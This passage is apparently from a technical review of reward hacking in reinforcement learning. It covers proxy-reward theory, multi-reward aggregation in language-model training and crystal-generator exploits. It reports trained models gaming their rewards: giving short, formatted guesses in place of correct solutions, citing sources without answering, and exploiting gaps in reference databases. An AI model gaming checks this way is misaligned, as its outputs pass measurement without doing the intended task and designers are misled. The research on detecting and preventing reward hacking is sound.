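*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why training might make that move. Suppose a clip has smoothness x and an amount of motion y. Its true value is 3x + 4y, but the reward counts only x. The generator's limited ability keeps 4x + 3y at or below 12.

| Stage | x | y | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
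| Start | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Limit reached | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| End | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

At first, smoothness improves at no cost. Once the generator reaches its limit, it can gain smoothness only by giving up motion.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such training converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. In this example, y stops at 0, and the final clip is still better than the first. If y could fall to −3, the true value would end at 3.75. A second theorem gives conditions under which any incomplete reward eventually does arbitrarily large damage. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any extreme change must be either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns.

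Both theorems assume that the attributes compete for a shared resource and that the reward always rises with the attributes it includes. A physical check with a ceiling violates the second assumption, because once the residual is zero, sacrificing other attributes can't raise the reward further. In practice, a moving object's measured residual seldom reaches zero, so the agent can still gain reward by reducing motion. The possible damage is limited, though, because an empty clip is close to the worst outcome.

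One remedy in the paper is to hold fixed the attributes that the reward omits, as the appearance reward for falling objects roughly does. The other is to keep revising the reward as different attributes become the most urgent.

### Hitting a wall, and stopping there

The example also illustrates the geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). In this explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side.

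In the example, the side is the line 4x + 3y = 12. The proxy and the true objective point 53 degrees apart, which is close enough for both to improve at first. But once training reaches the line, following it loses 4 units of motion for every 3 units of smoothness gained, so true value falls. Each time training hits another side, it may turn in a direction that lowers true value. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the team's experiments, which used small simulated worlds and randomly generated rewards.

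The proposed remedy is to stop training early. The stopping rule uses an angle θ, which must be at least as large as the real angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of policy change drops below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. In the example, the gain is 1 per unit before the wall and 0.6 along it. Since sin 53° is 0.8, training stops at the wall, where the true value peaks at 12.5.

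This rule stops optimisation as soon as continuing would make any true objective within the angle θ worse. It prevented every decline in the experiments, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. If the designers had wanted only smoothness, stopping at the wall would have given them 1.5 instead of 3.

The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, which suits digital outputs, and it applies whether or not the reward has a ceiling. For a physical check, θ is hard to find because this angle weights every possible output equally, and nearly all possible videos are meaningless noise. A designer can more realistically stop training when samples start to look worse, as the team that trained generators on differential equations did.

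### Penalties for leaving the original policy

Instead of stopping, a designer can use regularisation, usually with the KL divergence as the measure of distance. The objective is then

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked much like early stopping. True reward depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty did not improve the result at any given distance, although the team warns that other settings might change this.

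Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, the chance of an error above 1,000 is one in a million. A policy that produces such errors in one output in 100 raises its average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that produces errors above a million gains the same 20 with only one such error in 100,000 outputs, and its KL divergence is 0.00015. By making its errors larger and rarer, a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its outputs stay the same.

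The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. It also applies only when rewards have no upper limit. A residual check doesn't meet that condition, but a stability reward that keeps rising for crystals below the hull might.

A ceiling on the reward also makes the penalty more dependable. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, the odds of one output relative to another can grow by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. A loophole that started in 1 of 1,000 outputs then stays below 1%. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the loophole could account for most outputs. The stronger penalty limits rare good outputs just as tightly, so it protects against loopholes partly by preventing improvement.

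Kwa and colleagues also have an encouraging theorem: if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Physical checks fail this theorem's conditions too, because their errors depend on the output. Independence matters even when errors are small. In one of the paper's examples, the checker is accurate except on outputs with true values between −1 and 1, where it makes normally distributed errors. Almost all the top scores then come from those mediocre outputs. (The paper puts the average true value of the very highest scorers at 0. The formula gives 1, but in either case it stops rising.)

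*Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee that doesn't need independence. It requires a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and the new policy must never do anything that the base policy never does. The theorem then gives this lower limit:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π/π_base over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.5 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25.

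The χ² divergence grows far more than KL when an agent shifts to rare behavior. Switching entirely to a one-in-1,000 clip gives a KL of 6.9 but a χ² of 999. With r at 0.8, the proxy would then have to improve by 19 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any benefit.

The paper also recommends measuring divergence in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its actions. Slightly lower insulin doses look harmless individually but can together lead to dangerous glucose levels. Pan and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Depending on the task, their detectors ranged from no better than guessing to fairly good.

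The results below are median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength tested. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
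| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevents the collapse in all three tasks. It recovers most of the possible gain in the glucose task but very little in the pandemic task. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because a designer who can't measure the true reward can't use it to choose the best penalty strength.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimising its repaired rewards can't produce a policy worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than never reversing a ranking, but much easier to achieve.

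Whether to penalise actions or situations matters a great deal for a walking robot, because its small errors accumulate. The two penalties are equivalent for a generator that produces one finished output, so the designer only has to choose the divergence. The theorem doesn't require a ceiling on the reward, but it does require a positive correlation between score and goal, which a correct physical law doesn't guarantee. If the original generator's smoothest clips are mostly those in which little moves, a low residual may already go with poor quality. A designer can check this by having people rate a sample of clips before training begins.

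## How can adding up valid rewards defeat the main goal?

A reward that tracks quality well by itself can still do damage when designers add it to another reward. Suppose one checker identifies correct answers without error, and a second identifies correctly formatted answers without error. Training on the sum of their rewards can still produce a model that formats its answers perfectly but gets fewer of them right.

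### What a sum hides

Suppose a mathematics answer can earn three rewards of 1 point each, for being correct, following the required format and staying within a length limit. A correct answer that breaks the format and runs too long scores 1. A wrong answer that follows the format but runs too long also scores 1. The training procedure receives only the total, so it treats the two answers as equally good. A wrong answer that follows the format and stays within the length limit scores 2, which is more than the correct answer earned.

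Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards for accuracy, format and length in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. (This is a different team from the one that trained generators on differential equations.) Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The total rose because the combined format and length rewards increased from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, outweighing the drop in accuracy.

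The answers also became much shorter, although the length reward gives full marks to any answer up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). It falls to zero at 3,000, where generation stops. An attempt that reaches this limit never gets to its answer section, so it can lose all three rewards, while a short guess collects two of them almost every time. Once most answers in a group are guesses, few are correct, so comparisons within the group contain little information about correctness. That makes it hard for training to recover.

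The team's remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection, keeps changing the weights during training. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

- shortfall = log(1 + exp(5 × (average over all rewards − this reward's average)))
- volatility = 1 + (this reward's standard deviation / its average)
- progress = log(1 + exp(−5 × the latest change in this reward's average))

A reward therefore gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1, format and length both average 0.9, and none of them is changing. If every score is 0 or 1, all three standard deviations are 0.3. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.84, and format and length get 0.08 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length now earns 0.16, while a correct answer that fails both checks earns 2.84.

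These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, averaged over three mathematics tests and scored out of 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With equal weights, training made the model much worse at mathematics than it was at the start. Giving accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards helped, but not enough. Under those weights, a correct but untidy answer and a wrong but tidy one both earn 1.5.

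The adaptive weights raised accuracy above its starting level, but scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 points lower on length than equal weights. Much of that loss comes from hard problems, where a long solution often reaches the token limit before it is complete. The three scores add up to a lower total with adaptive weights than with equal weights. That is a good reason not to use the plain sum as a target, though a designer whose software has to read every answer might still object to the lost formatting.

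The comparison with equal weights is convincing because the gap is so large. The evidence that all three factors are needed is much weaker. Removing any one of them lowers average accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points, but most of that drop comes from a test with only 30 distinct problems, where it amounts to two or three problems. The main tables also report single runs. The progress factor can have very little effect, since with the team's settings a batch that scores 0.1 above the running average changes it by less than 4%.

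The same problem appeared when the team rewarded answers to open questions for correctness and for citing their sources. On one test, weighting the two rewards equally raised a Llama model's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the model cited a document containing the name the question asked for but never gave the name.

Equal weights don't always cause harm. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, improved from 8.5 to 15.9 in mathematics with equal weights and to 18.6 with adaptive ones. Its format score hardly fell. The adaptive weights added only about half a point when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

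Adaptive weighting does not account for which reward matters most. It helped in mathematics because accuracy was both the main reward and the one that lagged. If a flawed or unattainable reward had lagged instead, the formula would have given it more weight. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not validate the rewards.

### A guess against an honest attempt

Li and colleagues study this failure in a small mathematical model with a main reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. For a single prompt, the policy can guess, aiming only for the auxiliary reward, make an honest attempt at the task, or do something useless that earns nothing.

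Two numbers describe the prompt, the compatibility c and the main success rate p. The compatibility is the chance that an output earns both rewards, and it is the same for guesses and attempts. When an output doesn't earn both, a guess earns only the auxiliary reward, while an attempt earns only the main reward with probability p and nothing otherwise.

With c = 0.1 and p = 0.9, an attempt earns the main reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The average rewards are:

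| Action | Main | Auxiliary | Sum | 0.9 × main + 0.1 × auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Attempt | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The attempt succeeds at the task nine times as often as the guess, but the guess has the higher sum of rewards. If the last column is the designers' true objective, training on the sum leads the agent to guess, which is worth less than a quarter as much as the attempt.

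This is reward hacking only because the true objective gives the main reward more weight than the sum does. Designers who cared equally about correctness and brevity would be right to prefer the guess. The theory therefore shows that an equally weighted sum is a poor way to express a strong preference for the harder goal, not that sums are wrong in general.

With any weights, the average rewards are:

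guess = c·w_main + w_aux

attempt = (c + (1 − c)p)·w_main + c·w_aux

Subtracting the second from the first gives

guess − attempt = (1 − c)(w_aux − p·w_main)

The guess therefore has a higher expected reward than an attempt whenever w_aux / w_main is greater than p. With equal weights the ratio is 1, so the guess has the higher expected reward unless attempts always succeed. Compatibility changes the size of the gap but not which option earns more, so the existence of short correct answers isn't enough to make attempts the better option.

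The condition limits the auxiliary weight more tightly on harder tasks. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, an auxiliary weight of half the main weight is safe, but if they succeed 5% of the time, it has to stay below a twentieth of the main weight. A training set usually contains problems of very different difficulty, so a single weight would have to be small enough for the hardest.

The model loses no reward by guessing on a problem it can never solve. But the same network answers every problem, so a habit of guessing learned on impossible problems could well spread to ones it can solve. The two-reward model covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out this effect.

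### Why training ends up there

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO, which compares outputs within a group, the probability of guessing goes to 1 if c and p are both below 1 and every action starts with a nonzero probability. This holds even if the policy rarely guesses at first, which a higher average reward for guessing wouldn't guarantee by itself. Their theorem covers any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, never lowers the score for an extra reward, and gives a higher score for one reward than for none.

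The proof pairs each guess with an attempt. With probability c, both outputs earn both rewards. Otherwise, the guess earns exactly one reward and the attempt earns one or none, so the guess's total reward is never lower and is sometimes higher. In GRPO, raising an output's own reward never lowers its advantage, so guesses have a higher average advantage than attempts under any current policy.

However, each update also depends on how often the policy tries an action, so a rare guess gains probability slowly, and attempts can gain it faster for a while. The useless action always earns the least, so it eventually disappears, leaving only guesses and attempts. Advantages average to zero over the policy, so guesses, which earn more, must then have a positive advantage and attempts a negative one. Attempts lose probability until almost none are left.

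The team calculated one such course with c = 0.1 and p = 0.9, starting from 45% attempts and 5% guesses. At first, attempts became more common and true reward rose with them. Then guesses took over and true reward fell towards 0.19. The policy took 10,235 updates to reach 99% guesses, so a designer who looked only at early training would have seen true reward rising.

The theorem follows the average update and ignores random variation between samples. It also doesn't apply to unequal weights, so the team calculated those cases numerically. The table gives the largest ratio of auxiliary to main weight at which attempts still win, when no output can earn both rewards:

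| Main success rate | Expected reward | GRPO, starting mostly with attempts | GRPO, starting mostly with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the main weight is safe, and a value of 0 means guesses won even at a ratio of 0.001. GRPO therefore tolerates higher auxiliary weights than expected reward does on easy tasks, but only much lower ones on hard tasks.

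When every answer in a group is wrong, giving an auxiliary reward a small weight doesn't limit its influence, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the weight. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and exactly one is brief. The brief answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether brevity is worth 0.5 or 0.001. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group of eight will contain no success 43% of the time.

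### Paying the auxiliary reward only for success

If no weight is safe for every problem, the designer can make the auxiliary reward conditional on the main one. Liu and colleagues had already recommended this after finding that models often pursue the easier reward whatever its weight. In their version, an output receives the easy reward only if its score on the hard one reaches a threshold. The version from Li and colleagues, trust-anchored gating, uses this formula when there is one auxiliary reward:

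R = r_main × (1 + λ·r_aux) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1. In the earlier example, a guess now averages 0.10 and an attempt averages 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.51. According to a second theorem, training then ends with attempts for any positive λ, if attempts sometimes succeed and c is below 1.

The formula has to give some reward for a correct long answer. A rule that gives credit only when both rewards are present gives guesses and attempts the same average reward, 0.10, so training does not favor attempts.

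The team tested these rules on two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The main reward was for solving a mathematics problem correctly. The auxiliary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens in one experiment and for answering with a negative number in the other. The negative-number reward was deliberately silly and fits only about 5% of the problems. The scores are pass@4, the share of problems a model solves at least once in four tries.

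| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Only if both are present | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
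| Gated | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When the brevity reward was part of an equally weighted sum, answers shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the answer template and a guessed number. Gating prevented this on both models and still made answers 33% and 44% shorter than those from training on correctness alone. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked in only one of four cases, which was the larger model with a reward that ruined the smaller one. On the smaller model, lower weights for negative answers delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

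Penalising distance from the starting model didn't fix the problem with the equal sum. A weak penalty had little effect, and a strong one stopped the models from learning.

Training on the sum raised the model's score to 0.220, almost three times where it started, but missed most of the gain from training on correctness alone, which reached 0.634. The starting model's score was low probably because it hit the 512-token limit on most problems. Its answers averaged 497 tokens, and even a blind guess scores better than an unfinished solution.

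Programming gives a cleaner example, in which the team rewarded programs for passing tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Training on the sum of the two rewards lowered the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350, because the sum favoured programs that finish quickly but give wrong results. Gating instead raised pass@4 to 0.595, about the same as training on correctness alone, and the programs ran somewhat faster.

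Brevity was a smaller problem for a 30-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The equal sum gave an accuracy of 0.579, gating 0.663 and correctness alone 0.708. But the reward for negative answers still made accuracy fall to 0.044 after most of the training had gone well. A larger model and a higher token limit don't remove the danger when the two rewards conflict.

### Where gating can fail

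Gating can lower accuracy even when it works. The 4B model's accuracy on a single try was 0.438 with gating, compared with 0.503 when it was trained on correctness alone. On the 1.7B model, 39% of the gated version's answers were short and wrong, although such answers never received any reward. With training on correctness alone, only 11% of answers were short, whether right or wrong. The model probably learned to answer briefly on problems it could solve, then did the same on problems that needed more work. On Llama models, every method that shortened the answers lowered accuracy substantially, and on the 8B model gating was barely better than the best alternatives.

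Comparing answers within a group causes another difficulty when all of them are correct, because the main reward is then the same for each and only the auxiliary reward separates them. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, give an example with each reward normalised separately within a group of eight. If all eight answers are correct and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 below the rest, that answer gets −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, a wrong answer gets −1.87. A trivial difference in length can thus bring a correct answer a larger penalty than a wrong answer gets in another group.

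In one experiment, a model trained on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing received gated length rewards throughout and a gated quality score for writing. It scored 7.9 points lower in mathematics than a version trained without the gated rewards, but 5.3 points higher in writing. A proposed fix adjusts the auxiliary scores so that they never reverse the order set by the main reward and never separate outputs that already have full marks. On average, this worked better than either keeping the gated rewards unchanged or dropping them. In mathematics, however, a correct short answer then earns no more than a correct long one, so a designer who wanted brevity loses most of the reason for including the length reward.

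Physical scores are often graded instead of pass-or-fail, so the designer must decide how high the main score has to be before the auxiliary rewards count. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying by a length factor is equivalent to gating when the main reward is 0 or 1. With graded rewards, hard thresholds did worse than multiplication and made answers too short. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a smooth gate for an agent that searches for information. The agent's main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1, and the gate multiplies the auxiliary rewards by F1 × sigmoid(F1). That factor is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Partly right answers therefore still earn some auxiliary reward, so a smooth gate protects the main goal less than a strict one.

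A more basic problem is choosing the main reward, which Li and colleagues automate. They train a copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far it moves, using the KL divergence per generated token. The reward that moves the model least becomes the main one. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls a model towards outputs it almost never produced before, such as a bare guess. The brevity reward moved the 1.7B model by 3.47, while the correctness reward moved it by 0.29. The method picked correctness in every experiment.

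That is encouraging, but a reward that moves the model only slightly isn't necessarily important. A reward that every output already earns can't change the model at all, so this method would choose it. In the team's three-action model, the movement depends on how rare the rewarded action was at the start, so a shortcut that is already common looks trustworthy. The method did better in the experiments than this theory suggests. Before training, 64% of the 1.7B model's programs already exited within 3 milliseconds, and the method still rejected a reward for doing so. Most designers know which reward scores the task and can skip the automatic choice.

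Gating also relies on the main reward being correct. If the checker for that reward accepts some wrong answers, those answers earn the auxiliary rewards too. The second theorem guarantees success at earning the main reward, whether or not that reward measures the intended goal.

### When a second reward helps

Combining rewards can also help, as in one study of image generation. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for, such as the right number of objects. With GenEval alone, the generators often drew the right objects but simplified the picture or left out the background. With an added reward that predicts human preferences, they still drew the right objects and produced fuller scenes.

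The second reward made the hacking milder and delayed it but did not end it. With enough training, shortcuts could still dominate, so the team recommends stopping early. A KL penalty only slowed the process, and runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached the same reward. The evidence for less hacking is mainly a comparison of sample images, which is weaker evidence than a count. Adding rewards lowered the main score only slightly. In a run with three equally weighted rewards, the larger generator reached 0.924 on GenEval, compared with 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone and 0.201 before training.

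*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar result for another image generator. Training on either prompt faithfulness or preference alone lowered the score for the other. Training on both, with each reward normalised separately, raised both scores, and it raised faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did. These scores measure the same two qualities that training rewarded, so they can't reveal a fault that neither reward detects.

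These results differ from the mathematics experiments mostly because of what the main reward leaves out. GenEval doesn't score the background, but a preference score falls when the background disappears, so adding the second reward penalises the main reward's shortcut. The appearance reward for falling objects worked in the same way. A correctness check on a mathematics problem leaves out much less. Adding a brevity reward there mainly created a new shortcut, because guessing loses little reward on a problem that the model would probably have got wrong anyway.

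It also matters whether an output has to give up one reward to gain the other. A generator can paint a detailed background and still draw three apples, but a model that has to answer in a few words can't work through a long calculation. In general, a shortcut wins if

w_aux × (auxiliary reward gained) > w_main × (main reward lost)

In the two-reward model, a guess gains 1 − c and loses (1 − c)p, which gives the earlier condition. For the pictures, leaving out the requested objects would raise the preference score only a little and lower the GenEval score a lot, so the condition probably doesn't hold.

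As a model improves during training, its attempts succeed more often and a larger auxiliary weight becomes safe. That suggests adding the auxiliary reward late, after the model can solve most of its training problems. But it shouldn't be added too late, because once every attempt in a group is correct, the auxiliary reward alone determines the updates, as in the mathematics runs that Leng and colleagues describe.

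### Units as the easy reward

In a physics problem, the reward for correct units is easier to get than the reward for a correct solution, because a model can write "12 newtons" without doing any mechanics. If you apply the two-reward model directly to Yang's weights of 1 for the right answer and 0.15 for units, guessing with the right units gets more reward on average than trying to solve any problem where attempts succeed less than 15% of the time.

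That is too pessimistic, because the two-reward model assumes that an attempt earns the auxiliary reward only when it also earns the other reward. A careful derivation can contain an algebra mistake and still end in newtons. Suppose instead that only 60% of full derivations end with recognised units, because some run out of room or stop at a symbolic formula. Guesses always have units and are right 1% of the time.

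| Problem | Full derivation | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Medium: derivations are right 20% of the time | 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.29 | 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 |
| Hard: derivations are right 5% of the time | 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.14 | 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 |

The same small weight is safe on the medium problem but harmful on the hard one. If every derivation ended with units, guessing would have no advantage and the unit reward would do no harm on either problem. Before training, a designer can count how often the model's full solutions already earn the unit reward. Whether unit checks cause this trouble in real training has to be tested separately.

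GRPO makes the hard problem worse. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them have units, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Cutting the weight of the units reward from 0.15 to 0.001 doesn't change these advantages. This can be harmless, because writing units is a good habit, but it becomes harmful if the answers with units are mostly guesses and the ones without are mostly unfinished derivations.

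Gating would reward correct units only when the final answer is also correct, which removes the incentive to guess. But it removes the partial credit that makes unit checks attractive on hard problems. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Gating also needs a trustworthy main reward, which many physical designs lack. Olympiad problems come with answers, but a generated video of a falling ball usually has no correct version to compare it with, and a new crystal has no laboratory result. The designer may therefore have to use one of the physical checks as the gate. If that check is the constant-acceleration residual, a motionless clip passes and can receive every other reward it qualifies for.

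## What happens when designers patch one loophole after another?

When an agent learns to exploit a physical check, the obvious response is to add a rule against the exploit and train again. Prakash and colleagues did this five times with a crystal generator and recorded what went wrong each time.

The generator, OMatG, starts with atoms in random positions and no elements chosen. In 63 small steps it moves the atoms, reshapes the cell that repeats to form the crystal, and picks an element for each atom. Earlier reinforcement learning on such generators mostly kept the elements fixed or influenced them only indirectly, but here the reward acts directly on the choice of elements. That choice largely determines whether a compound is stable, so training has more room to find both good compounds and loopholes.

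### What counts as a new material

Suppose the only known compound of elements A and B is AB, with an energy of −0.5 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. The generator outputs a crystal of A₃B with an energy of −0.20. The same atoms could instead form a mixture, half of them in AB and half in pure A, with an average energy of −0.25. The A₃B crystal is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the hull.

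The known materials that define the hull are called reference phases. If AB were missing from the database, the hull at this composition would be at 0, and the same crystal would appear to be 0.20 below it. Adding a reference phase can lower the hull but never raise it, so gaps in the database can only make a crystal look more stable than it is.

The team tested its generators with a public benchmark, LeMat-GenBench, which scores 2,500 structures from each. A structure counts as metastable if at least two of three learned potentials place it no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. It is unique if it doesn't repeat another structure in the set, and novel if it matches none of about 5.3 million known structures. The mSUN score is the share of structures that pass all three tests and so appear to be discoveries.

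### Five rewards and five exploits

The first reward measured how little the atoms moved when a potential relaxed the structure, shifting the atoms to lower their energy. The atoms in a stable crystal should hardly move. But a structure can also be at rest at a high energy, like a ball in a dip halfway up a hill, and training produced such structures. Under a stricter relaxation, the atom movement differed by only 0.045 ångströms between structures in the same group, which was noise, and learning stopped.

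A similar check makes more sense for molecules. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation*, rewarded a generator for small forces on the atoms and reported more stable and valid molecules on two datasets. A molecule can be useful as long as it keeps its shape, even if its atoms would have lower energy in another molecule. The crystal test is stricter because it compares each structure with everything else its atoms could form.

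The second crystal reward favored low formation energy, the energy of a crystal relative to its pure elements. Over 350 rounds, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium from 1% to 73%. The median formation energy reached −2.31 eV per atom, which looks excellent, but the median structure was 1.08 eV per atom above the hull. Fluorine binds strongly to many metals, so these atoms could form other compounds with even lower energies.

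The team then rewarded a low energy above the hull, with no cap on the reward for crystals below it. Training moved towards compounds of lithium and oxygen, in a region with few reference phases, where the potential wrongly predicted energies far below the hull. The largest errors therefore received the highest rewards, as with the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

Capping the reward at the score of a crystal on the hull removed this incentive. But a crystal could still reach the top score most easily where the database had few competitors for it. At this stage the reward also included a term for geometry, and training moved towards compounds of oxygen and fluorine, such as F₁₇O₃. The share of structures containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59% over 750 rounds.

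Even with a KL penalty on the choice of elements, the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%. The penalty was weak, so this result alone doesn't show that a stronger one would fail, but the next exploit appeared despite a penalty ten times as strong.

To fix this, the team withheld credit from any structure whose hull had fewer than 12 reference phases. They treat a stability claim there as unreliable rather than wrong, so the structure gets an advantage of zero and doesn't count towards its group's average. The fluorine share then fell from 12% to 7%, and the median number of reference phases stayed near 32, compared with 3 without the rule.

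Abstention created the fifth exploit. Training pushes probability away from below-average structures but not from those that trigger abstention. Pure elements always trigger it, because an element has only a few known forms near its lowest energy.

Many metals can also pack their atoms in several ways at nearly the same energy. Magnesium is normally hexagonal, for example, but the generator could arrange its atoms in a cubic structure. The result is close to the hull and matches nothing in the database, so it passes all three tests without being a new compound.

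During this run, the share of structures on poorly referenced hulls rose from 19% to 58%, and nearly all the growth came from single elements. The mSUN score rose from 13.4% to 37.6%, but 502 of the 939 apparent discoveries, or 53.5%, were repacked elements. Apparent discoveries that were compounds rose only from 329 to 437. The team also ran 20 of the repacked elements through the evaluation code of MatterGen, another crystal generator, and 16 passed.

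Reinforcement learning caused this behavior rather than merely amplifying a habit the model already had. A repeat of the experiment used a model that had first learned from a database about 20 times as large. That model produced no single-element discoveries in 1,000 structures before reinforcement learning and 104 afterwards.

Handling missing reference data is a general problem. Cao's *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (2026) presents software for comparing crystal-search methods. Its default reward gives stability 80% of the weight and sets the stability term to zero if the energy above the hull is unavailable. That is safe if zero is the worst possible score, but zero is the best score on the scale that Prakash and colleagues use. The reward also gives 10% of the weight to abundance, which it judges by average atomic number. This term would favour beryllium, which is rare and toxic, over iron. Cao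 presents the formula as a starting point for users to replace.

### The final reward

The finished reward of Prakash and colleagues is

r = −1 + c(s + n + 1) + 0.4m

Here s is stability, from −1 to 0, and n is 1 for a structure that is both unique and novel. The factor c falls from 1 to 0 as a composition is repeated within a group, and m is a bonus from 0 to 1 for compositions that bring the batch closer to the variety in the training database. Each part answers an earlier failure:

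| Part of the reward | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No stability score above 0 | Seeking crystals far below the hull |
| s = −1 for anything more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull | Full credit for obvious errors in the potential |
| No update from hulls with fewer than 12 reference phases | Drifting to oxygen–fluorine compounds and similar cases |
| s = −1 for single elements | Repacking known elements |
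| The factor c and the bonus m | Repeating a few favourable compositions |

Without the bonus m, a new compound on the hull scores 1, and one 0.07 eV per atom above it scores 0.93. A new packing of magnesium scores 0. An exact copy of a known stable compound also scores 0, because a compound must be new as well as stable to earn the reward.

The last row of the table addresses a failure that Park and Walsh (2025) found in their own generator, Chemeleon2, and described in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*. When they removed the diversity reward and kept only stability and creativity (their term for uniqueness and novelty combined), the generator produced nearly the same composition over and over, with slight changes to the cell and the atoms' positions. Each version counted as unique and novel because the structural test treated small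 distortions as differences.

### How much better are the crystals?

The table compares Prakash and colleagues' main results. The last column, which can be calculated from the previous two, excludes every apparent discovery on a hull with fewer than 12 reference phases.

| Training | Apparent discoveries in 2,500 | Share with few references | Discoveries with enough references |
|---|---|---|---|
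| OMatG before reinforcement learning | 336 (13.4%) | 21.7% | 263 |
| Best-of-N, ranked by stability | 192 (7.7%) | 0% | 192 |
| Elements frozen during training | 245 (9.8%) | 12.2% | 215 |
| Final reward without the single-element penalty | 939 (37.6%) | 63.4% | 344 |
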